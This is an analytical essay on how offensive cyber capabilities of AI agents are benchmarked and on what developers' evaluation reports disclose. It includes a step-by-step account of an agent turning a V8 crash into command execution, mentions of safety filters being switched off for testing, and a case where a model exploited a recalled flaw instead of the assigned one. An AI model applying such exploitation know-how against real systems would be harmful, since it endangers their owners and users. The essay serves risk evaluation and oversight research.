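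The team withheld the four hardest challenges (rce, sshhijack, nodecontrol and bashhist) because it feared that attackers might use them to train better hacking agents. It also wanted to use them to check whether future models had merely learned the public challenges. That check is useful because the 11 public challenges were new only to models trained before October 2024.

Because some of 3CB's challenges are secret, outsiders can't reproduce the averages over all 15. They also can't use the benchmark to test Execution, Lateral Movement or Command and Control, because every challenge for those tactics is secret.

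Some of the secrecy also seems to achieve little. Anyone can hide a password in a list of old commands, so withholding bashhist keeps no dangerous knowledge from attackers. And the team directed readers to a public log of GPT-4o's successful run on rce. An attacker could learn from that log, as could a future model trained on it.

The version of 3CB in Inspect covers still less. Only nine of its 11 tasks come from the paper's list, and those nine cover nine tactics. The Inspect version lacks the Persistence and Exfiltration challenges. Its other two tasks, a small programming exercise that calculates a factorial and one that involves navigating the GitHub website, have no obvious connection to attacking.

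The 3CB team expected its challenges to be toy tasks compared with real operations, though it thought other benchmarks were even more toy-like. It left out social manipulation because, it said, other benchmarks dealt with it. It also acknowledged that it could not claim its results would carry over to the real world, even though the abstract of *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* promises to "rigorously assess the real-world offensive capabilities" of agents.

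The team also said it believed that the most advanced testing was happening inside the leading AI companies, AISI and their best contractors. If so, this supports the complaint that evaluations are secretive but weakens the complaint that they neglect offensive skills, because nobody outside could know what those tests left out.

### Whether later work followed the catalogue

Anurin and colleagues invited others to extend 3CB to all 637 techniques and sub-techniques, but there is little sign that anyone did. The repository has eight changes and no formal releases, and the 2026 updates to the Inspect version concern the software that runs the tasks.

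Researchers still use the catalogue as a reference. For example, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) reviews a paper that maps language models' abilities onto it. But several newer tests are built around the course of an attack. For one set of 50 challenges, researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked out seven typical attack chains and looked for the stages where AI could save attackers the most effort. This deals with the weighting problem that counting techniques leaves open, because it focuses testing on the stages that would matter most to an attacker.

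Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses multi-step scenarios in which the model has to choose between branches, respect constraints and recover from unexpected situations. This improves coverage, but the benchmark is less transparent because Irregular keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

Cyber ranges come closest to testing whether a model can combine its skills. On the 32-step range "The Last Ones", AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, second only to Mythos Preview. Separate challenges can't measure this kind of progress, because each one starts the agent in the right place, whether or not it could have got there by itself.

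## What offensive tests cover now and what they leave out

Testing moved much closer to real attacks in 2025 and 2026. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes a two-year progression from multiple-choice questions to CTFs and then to long autonomous attacks on cyber ranges. Models now have to write attack code that works on real software, carry an intrusion through a whole network, or break into products with no planted flaws.

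### Challenges chosen from attackers' habits

Google DeepMind developed the 50 challenges from Google's catalogue of attempts to use AI in attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists the seven attack patterns behind them: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a service until it fails), interception of communications, two common attacks on websites, and zero-day attacks, which use flaws still unknown to the software's makers. The researchers favoured common, damaging patterns that AI seemed likely to make easier.

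The researchers looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most time, money or skill. They used data on past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. Finding a new flaw can take an expert months, so a model that does it quickly changes who can afford the attack, whereas speeding up a stage that already took little time, money or skill changes very little.

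The challenges came from the private library of a contractor, Pattern Labs, which reduces the risk of contamination. The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and allowed it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. By skill, the results were:

| Skill | Solve rate over challenges | Count that fits |
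|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and blame) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The counts are an inference from the percentages, but they add up to exactly 11 of 50.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that evaluators concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access after a break-in), where AI shows "significant potential". Their scores support the claim of potential for evasion, based on about six successes, but not for reconnaissance, where the model seems to have solved one challenge in nine. The better reason to test reconnaissance is that attackers were already asking AI models to research targets and published vulnerabilities, as the catalogue of misuse shows.

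### From a crash to a working exploit

After finding a flaw, an agent may still need to do much more work to exploit it. In the web shop from the first section, a single request could be enough. Errors in how a large program handles its memory are much harder to exploit, because at first the attacker may only be able to crash the program.

*CyberGym* (2025) gives an agent a description of a known flaw and the code from before the repair, and tests only whether the agent can produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark has 1,507 such tasks from 188 software projects.

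*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where that work ends. It gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw and asks for an exploit, meaning attack code that makes the target run commands it should never run. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 involve V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers), and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Of the 11 earlier security benchmarks the paper lists, only four require exploitation, and those have 320 tasks in total.

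One run shows how much work the agent has to do. GPT-5.4 received a five-line program that crashed only the debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the ordinary version. The agent worked out that V8 was treating another kind of object as text, and it built an object that made the engine read past the end of its proper memory. It extended this until it could read memory anywhere in the program, located a function that runs system commands, and made the program call that function to reveal the flag.

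Capturing the flag isn't enough for a success. A second AI agent reads the record of the run and checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. The main runs had a two-hour limit and the target's standard defences switched off. The team then repeated the successful tasks with those defences switched on:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes through the intended flaw | Successes with defences on |
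|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 17% of the tasks, but nobody knows how many of the tasks can be solved, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw and some flaws may be impossible to exploit. All their runs combined, including some with a six-hour limit, succeeded on 239 tasks.

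Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on successes but only slightly ahead on flags, because GPT-5.5 more often got in through a different flaw. Successes are the stricter count and are better for comparing models on the same problem. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the flag count is arguably closer to what a risk assessment needs.

The defences stopped about seven in ten of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than eight in ten of GPT-5.5's. They include address randomisation, which puts a program's code and data in unpredictable places in memory. GPT-5.4's attack on V8 failed once the team switched the defences back on. Most real targets have these protections, so Mythos Preview's 45 exploits with them on are a better guide than its 157 with them off to what it could do in two hours outside the laboratory. It could do more with more time, since it was still finding new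 exploits well after two hours in the extended runs, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within 30 minutes.

The team arranged for the developers' safety filters to be off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 never attempted an exploit. The benchmark also leaves out Windows and mobile phones and gives no credit for partial progress.

### Long scenarios and real products

ExploitGym hands the agent a flaw and a way to trigger it. Two benchmarks from Irregular withhold that help.

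CyScenarioBench tests agents on multi-step scenarios. To create them, Irregular takes a real incident, extracts the attacker's decisions and the constraints on them, and arranges these into a tree of possible routes to the goal. It then builds a new network where an agent can attempt those routes. Some scenarios include recordings of meetings in which the agent has to find login details. An agent that obtains a password must work out which machines will accept it, and decide whether to move to another machine or gain more control of the current one.

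Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on these scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at least once in nine of the ten. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and Irregular acknowledges that its simulated networks can't fully reproduce the complexity and human behaviour of real ones.

The other benchmark, Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, replaces simulated targets with real phones, databases, browsers and routers that have no planted flaws. In one challenge, the agent controls a phone app with no special permissions and must steal a file from the Downloads folder. Every model starts from the same position with the same tools and goal, but must find its own route. Some challenges use an old version of a product with a known flaw, and Irregular marks these separately because they don't test discovery.

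This design creates a scoring problem. When a tester plants a flaw, she knows how hard it is to find. When nobody knows a solution, she has to guess the difficulty from such things as the programming language, the strength of the defences and how closely experts have already examined the code. Irregular sorts its challenges into four bands this way before any model attempts them. The share of challenges solved in each band was:

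| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on either. Irregular warns that any single prediction may be wrong and that readers should look at the whole suite. But here whole bands seem to be in the wrong order, so "39% of Hard challenges" is less impressive than it sounds. The rise from 34 to 86 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the bands.

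Astra also found several zero-days. One let it run commands on a server through a widely used open-source database. Another gave it control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had disabled the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack. A third let a phone app with read-only access to text messages change or delete them. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

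Results from tests on real products also go out of date. Makers fix some flaws, and researchers publish others, after which the test measures whether a model can use public information rather than discover flaws. Irregular therefore says comparisons are valid only between models tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. A model that scores higher in September than another did in June may have had an easier test.

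### The 32-step range

AISI's range "The Last Ones" tests whether an agent can keep an intrusion going. AISI says the network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network but no login details. According to The Decoder, the agent must find vulnerabilities, steal logins, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
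|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first reported result | 2 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5, later reported result | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not reported |

The Decoder reported the first GPT-5.5 result, and the security news site CyberScoop reported the later one and the newer Mythos Preview's six completions. A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to mean anything. For weaker models, the average number of steps completed is more informative. Opus 4.6 never finished but got halfway on average, and counting only complete attacks would have given it the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

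The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls the two ranges almost saturated and mentions a third, "Doing Life", that no model had yet solved. Models have since also solved AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy.

"The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent can scan all 20 machines noisily, try hundreds of passwords and leave its files behind. Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten attempts, which shows that it can plan and persist through a long attack, but not whether it could do so undetected.

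### How fast the tests wear out

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says that his firm's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the firm regarded those benchmarks as "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if people believe its agents beat every test. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so their scores are weak evidence of what an unmodified model can do.

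As Irregular points out, testers can still use a saturated benchmark to compare smaller models, check a particular skill, or notice that a new model has become worse. But they can't use it to measure the limits of the best models' abilities, which is what a safety assessment most needs to establish. ExploitGym and FrontierCyber were not yet saturated when their results appeared, though that may change, given that Astra more than doubled its predecessor's FrontierCyber score.

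### Defenders, victims and neglected stages

Harder targets don't by themselves fill the gaps in coverage. The newer tests differ in what stands between the agent and its goal:

| Test | Protections on the target | Anything that reacts to the attack | People to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's 50 challenges | In some challenges | Detection systems, in the evasion challenges | None described |
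| ExploitGym | Standard ones, on or off | Nothing | None |
| CyScenarioBench | Yes | Simulated monitoring tools | Simulated employees |
| FrontierCyber | Mostly those of the real product | Not yet | None described |
| The Last Ones | No defensive tools | Nothing | None described |

Passive protections are now fairly common in offensive tests. *PACEbench*, from October 2025, put three of its targets behind up-to-date web application firewalls, which filter out requests that look like attacks. None of the seven models it tested got past them. The researchers inferred that models did not yet pose a general threat. Their evidence was weak, because the seven included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but none of the most capable models of the day. Seven months later, the best models tested in ExploitGym got past a different set of standard defences dozens of times.

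Active defence is much rarer. A firewall behaves the same way however often an agent probes it, but a person who notices can cut off the agent's access, change the passwords and look for what else it has touched. CyScenarioBench comes closest to testing this, with monitoring tools that respond to what the agent does, but its published scores don't separate the runs in which those tools mattered. Irregular describes challenges that require the agent to avoid setting off alarms as only a possible extension of FrontierCyber.

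This gap matters more because evasion is the one skill in which the latest models show no clear progress. In Irregular's set of 22 short challenges, Astra averaged 100% in both network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 94% and 85%. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. On a different set of challenges in 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash was strongest at avoiding detection. The two sets may be too different to compare directly, and few of Irregular's 22 challenges test evasion. Still, the evidence suggests that an alert defender, which hardly any test includes, would be a serious obstacle.

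Some stages of an attack also get little attention. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 widely used benchmarks and found that none covered exploit chaining (combining several flaws) or command and control (directing machines after compromising them). That is a fair description of those 11, but other tests do cover these stages. *PACEbench* has five challenges in which the agent must use one compromised machine to reach the next, and 3CB has a command-and-control challenge, though it is secret. Because these tests are few and either small or private, outside researchers can study these stages only on a small scale.

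Social manipulation remains the largest gap relative to its importance. Rodriguez and colleagues list phishing first among attack patterns and describe it as a leading way for attackers to get in. The three types of challenge they describe involve exploiting vulnerabilities, evading detection and attacking networks, but not persuading people. Because the team used existing challenges, it could use its analysis of what attackers do to choose among them, but not to test skills that no existing challenge covered.

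CyScenarioBench simulates employees who vary in wariness and respond to attempts to deceive them. This improves on 3CB's target, who opened every link. Testers don't know whether simulated employees are as easy to fool as real ones, and they can't find out without experiments on people.

### What defenders gain

Another complaint about cyber evaluations is that they focus too much on offence. Many of the skills are dual-use, so a score for attacking doesn't show how well a model could help with defence.

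The research organisation RAND gave participants, including novices and people with technical backgrounds, eight hours to attempt hacking challenges with access to the best chatbots of August 2025. Access to the chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer. They ran it with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 and gave it instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, and using the models cost less than $20 in total.

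The comparison changes two things at once, because the 2026 models were newer and also acted for themselves instead of advising a person. This hardly affects the practical question of what a novice could now achieve. A more important limitation is that the team ran the agents itself, so the claim about novices is an inference, although a plausible one. The team also had to step in when a process got stuck. One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so not every run began from a clean start. The researchers present this as a finding about attackers, who might do the same on a badly repaired system.

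Sperisen and colleagues caution that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which offence-only tests such as CTFs don't measure. They recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They concede that such tests would cost much more and that the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested both sides with the same scaffold. The offensive tasks were 39 of the Cybench challenges. For defence, agents answered 31 questions from a public training exercise about a defaced website and a ransomware outbreak, by searching through the victim's logs. The researchers then calculated how each model would have scored if they had stopped every attempt that cost more than $0.80:

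| Model | Offence: score at $0.80, then at full budget | Defence: score at $0.80, then at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6%, 74.4% | 91.3%, 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1%, 86.3% | 73.0%, 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5%, 94.0% | 74.1%, 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9%, 43.9% | 73.8%, 77.8% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attack more reliably than it helps defence, where choosing the right searches matters more. If this is right, rich attackers gain more from AI than rich defenders do. The table only partly supports this conclusion. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit the pattern, but GPT-5.5 gained more in defence. DeepSeek v4 Pro's offensive result is uninformative because its original budget was below $0.80. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve in defence, and GPT-5.5 had little in offence. The best evidence for the conclusion is DeepSeek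 v4 Flash, which had plenty of room to improve in defence but still scored only 73.9% when the researchers doubled its full budget.

The defensive scores have a bigger weakness, which is that models can earn many of the points without investigating. The exercise dates from 2017, and when the researchers removed all the tools and logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. The models had probably seen the answers or could guess them, so a score of 94% is not a reliable measure of investigative skill.

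In the study, Claude Fable 5 refused every offensive task but earned 88.4% of the points in defence. DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, refused nothing. A developer's safeguards may therefore reserve much of a model's benefit for defenders, but only until a freely available model is good enough for attackers to use instead.

Neither study measures the balance between attack and defence. Scores on hacking puzzles and log searches have no common unit, and answering questions about a finished attack doesn't test whether a defender can stop one in progress. To measure the balance, testers would have to run the same attack against defenders with and without AI.

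### From ability to harm

Even a test with a perfect mix of attack and defence would measure only what models can do. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that this isn't enough to assess risk. Risk analysts identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and work out how much harm it would do. A capability test helps identify the hazard and estimate its frequency, because a tool that fails won't attract many users. It doesn't measure whether attackers have a reason to adopt the tool or what would happen if they did.

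Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models can write fluent emails cheaply and in any quantity. An industry group recorded a sharp fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. This suggests that attackers had been short of web addresses, not well-written emails.

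Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, researchers who measure how convincing a model's emails are have been testing the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that the figures could also be explained by criminals adopting new tools slowly, in which case the increase is still to come.

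One study tested three leading models of 2024 with 100 neutrally worded technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. The study rated the overall risk as moderate, which is lower than these numbers alone might suggest, because the help sped up known techniques and was useful mainly to people who already had some expertise.

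RAND found that by April 2026, agents could solve hacking challenges without expert instructions. This removes one of the two reasons Lukošiūtė and Swanda gave for calling the risk moderate. It weakens their verdict but supports their method, since they had named ease of use as something to watch and had warned that better models could change their answer.

They also give the best argument against their own position, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up, so it makes sense to track many of them and treat a rising score as an early warning. Incident data can't provide that warning because it exists only after someone has been attacked.

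*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds that incident data may get worse. The most detailed records of how attackers use AI are the logs of companies that run models for their customers, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no such logs. Investigators often can't tell afterwards whether the attacker used AI. The essay also cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to the police. Its author is more optimistic that testers can keep a rough overview of what models can do if they build active defenders into their ranges and measure stealth.

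The early-warning argument has merit, but neither work measures how much warning defenders have actually gotten from capability tests. Early warnings can also be false. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a decade of research on subtly altered images that fool image-recognition systems. The landmark paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they know of no documented case of criminals using the technique to do harm. They answer the early-warning argument by noting that defenders have limited time and must still choose which warnings to act on.

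Testers can make that choice easier by reporting costs, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5's successful exploits cost an average of about $23 each. But an attacker can't know in advance which flaws will yield an exploit, and has to pay for the failures too. The 898 tasks cost an average of $34.55 each, which works out to about $260 for each of the 120 successes, with the target's defences switched off. To judge whether that price would attract criminals, readers would also need to know what criminals pay for people or existing tools to do the same work.

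## What published reports disclose about cyber tests

Outsiders learn about most cyber tests from the developers' own reports. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), he accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of publishing results without explaining why those results meant the models were safe.

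OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but its research agent, Deep Research, solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI did not say what score would count as dangerous. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to make its conclusion believable, but it did not give a threshold either.

Anthropic named two sets of network tests as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. In the first set, Claude Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, while the older Sonnet 3.7 solved none of the four. For the second set, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of the three ranges. Anthropic still concluded that it had ruled out dangerous capabilities.

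Stein-Perlman also argued that developers failed to elicit their models' full capabilities and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests missed. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He admitted that he had cherry-picked such examples because the public information did not allow a systematic analysis. He wanted companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, and he thought that doing so should be easy.

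These criticisms suggest seven questions to ask of any report: what the developer tested, which version of the model it used, which safeguards were on, what scaffold and budget the model had, how many attempts it was given, how well humans do on the same tasks, and how the developer used the results to judge risk.

### Three developers' answers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most capable model that OpenAI had broadly released. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the first model from a developer that lets anyone download its models' weights. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is about a much smaller programming model, also downloadable. In their sections on cyber capabilities, the three developers answer the questions as follows:

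| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Beam | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Four public benchmarks, two internal ones, long attacks on two real products, three suites run by Irregular | 50 private challenges from Irregular, plus a separate evaluation by Irregular | WMDP questions, Cybench, 10 practice machines, 12 private exploit-writing tasks |
| Model version | Not specified | Not specified | Pre-release model, not fine-tuned for misuse |
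| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Ordinary safety training left in place |
| Scaffold and budget | Varies; up to 64 subagents in the attacks on real products | Reflection's own scaffold, 1,000 commands | Minimal agent with two tools, 15 minutes per attempt |
| Attempts | Five on ExploitBench, one and four on SRE-Bench, not stated for the real products | Not stated | Ten, of which one has to succeed |
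| Human baseline | None | None | None beyond Cybench's human solve times |
| Judgement | Critical: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems | Limited: in line with comparable open-weight models | Moderate: no more capable than other open models |

Meta gives the fullest account of its settings. It lists the sampling settings for every model and explains that it chose the 15-minute limit because successful runs usually finished well before then. The 10 practice machines come from Hack The Box, an online training platform. Meta also discloses that it told the agent which types of vulnerability each machine had, and that when the agent failed a step, it supplied the answer and let the agent continue.

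None of the four models in the comparison compromised a machine, although on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps. Because Meta discloses the hints the agents received, readers can see that this failure is more reassuring than it would be without them. Readers can also see that the result is limited, because the agents had only a command line and Python, without the specialised tools a human attacker would use.

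OpenAI describes its settings separately for each test. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt ended with the model running its own code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Because one success in five was enough, the score shows that Astra could complete every task, but not how reliably it could do so.

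OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different V8 flaw and used that one to run its code. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws made public after Astra's training cutoff. Astra still ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two previously unreported flaws. This is a good example of the transparency critics had asked for, because OpenAI disclosed both the reason to discount the perfect score and the results on the newer flaws.

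OpenAI also discloses changes that affect comparisons with other results. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI decided that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably identify which piece of code had caused a failure, so it added another AI agent to check. It also used a newer version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks instead of 898, kept the agent offline, and limited tokens but not time. Astra's ExploitGym result is therefore not comparable with those Wang and colleagues got with a two-hour limit.

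In tests, Astra attacked two widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised the runs for safety but were not allowed to give the model ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from ordinary to higher privileges within 12 hours.

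OpenAI withholds the products' names, configurations and technical details because some systems may still be vulnerable. It also omits the number of attempts and the cost, although disclosing these would not help an attacker exploit the flaws. Astra's two successes would be much stronger evidence of its abilities if OpenAI tried only two products than if it tried twenty.

### Missing baselines and unexplained failures

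OpenAI does not state in Astra's card whether the model's safeguards were on during the cyber benchmarks. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completes only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, so it could hardly have scored 100% on ExploitBench unless OpenAI had relaxed them. OpenAI is clearer in the biology chapter, where it reports results for the most sensitive tests from a "helpful-only" version, meaning one without the usual training to refuse.

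The biology chapter also has human baselines. On one set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's rough threshold is 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.78%. In the cyber chapter, OpenAI compares Astra mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers learn that the model has improved but not how it compares with a skilled person.

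Reflection tested Beam on 40 of Irregular's short challenges and the 10 long scenarios of CyScenarioBench. Irregular had rated 14 of the 50 as easy, 21 as medium, 14 as hard and one as expert. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models compared, but it did not solve the expert one.

According to Reflection, this means Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation". But Beam missed five of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of them. A model that does relatively badly on easy tasks and well on hard ones may be failing for reasons other than lack of skill, such as refusing some tasks or struggling with the scaffold. Reflection doesn't report how often Beam refused a cyber task or how many attempts each challenge allowed,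 although it does say that it ran its automated biological tests three times.

Reflection admits that it had not tuned its scaffold for security work and that a better one could raise the score "materially". It argues that the drop from medium to hard challenges is too steep for this to change its conclusion. The drop alone would not be convincing, since a poor scaffold might hurt most on long tasks. Irregular's separate evaluation gives better support. Beam averaged between 43% and 60% success in each category of short tasks but completed none of the long scenarios.

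Developers sometimes publish incorrect settings. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, replacing "a 1M token limit" in one section with "an unlimited token budget". OpenAI has updated the Astra card several times, once to correct health results from a misconfigured evaluation. Both companies list these changes at the front of the card, which helps readers who quoted an earlier figure if they check the card again.

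### Anthropic's cards and AISI's tests

Anthropic reports five cyber evaluations in its card for Claude Opus 5: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. The first three also appear in OpenAI's card for Astra, which makes comparisons between developers easier than when each company relied on its own hacking challenges.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, describes OSS-Fuzz as an internal test in which the model must find and exploit flaws without guidance. Opus 5 found flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos models, which seem more specialised, but exploited far fewer. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind with six hours. Anthropic's disclosure of both budgets matters because a reader who saw only the two-hour results would think the models nearly equal.

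Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not judge these results against a formal cyber threshold. Its capability thresholds are set by its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Opus 4.8 card lists assessments under that policy for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. It reports the cyber tests separately.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows the same difference in its layout. The chapter on automated AI research has separate sections for the reasoning behind Anthropic's determination and for the conclusion. The cyber chapter has a short introduction on capabilities and mitigations, followed by four benchmarks.

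Anthropic acts on cyber results, as its response to Mythos Preview showed, but readers have no stated threshold to check such decisions against. In a later card, Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released and match or exceed Mythos 5. Stein-Perlman's objection to the Opus 4 results also applies to this summary, because readers can judge a model's danger from a comparison with an earlier model only if they know how dangerous the earlier one was.

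The Opus 5 card also includes outside tests. According to the blog post *It was in the system card*, Anthropic reproduced AISI's findings word for word. AISI had tested an early version of the model on three cyber ranges, with 100 million tokens per attempt. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. These details answer most of the seven questions in a few lines. The card also notes that Anthropic released a different version from the one AISI tested.

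Even AISI's figures can be hard to reconcile. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's later results, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The tasks may have differed, or AISI may have run Mythos Preview again. GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview's later score but not its April score, so the narrow lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better model.

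AISI believes that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic likewise says that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks. If they are right, developers need to run cyber tests even on models they built for other purposes.

### From a score to a judgement about risk

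OpenAI judged Astra against its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the company's capability thresholds. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The attacks on the browser and the operating system fit the first description, except that they cover two products rather than "many". In an internal OpenAI test on software resembling parts of the company's own systems, Astra also broke into 10 of 22 targets, almost all through previously unknown flaws, while Sol broke into one. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed these findings or what result would have kept Astra below Critical.

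The gap is less worrying than it would be for a claim of safety, since a developer that wrongly calls its model dangerous will usually adopt unnecessary safeguards. It still matters, because a reputation for dangerous capabilities can be good publicity, as the sceptics suspected with Mythos Preview. OpenAI has, however, stopped presenting high scores as evidence that a model is safe, which was the oddest feature of the 2025 reports.

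Reflection and Meta assess risk by comparing their models with other open models. Under Reflection's policy, a Limited rating means the model does not materially change the balance between attack and defence or expand the threats already posed by comparable open-weight models. Meta compared Code World Model with three open models from 2025 and concluded that it added no new risk.

This is a sensible question for a downloadable model, because attackers can already use the other models and withholding a weaker one would not stop them. But the reference point moves with every release. Each new model could be slightly better than the best one available and still pass, until the models could do things that none of the developers would have accepted at the start. A fixed threshold would prevent this gradual increase.

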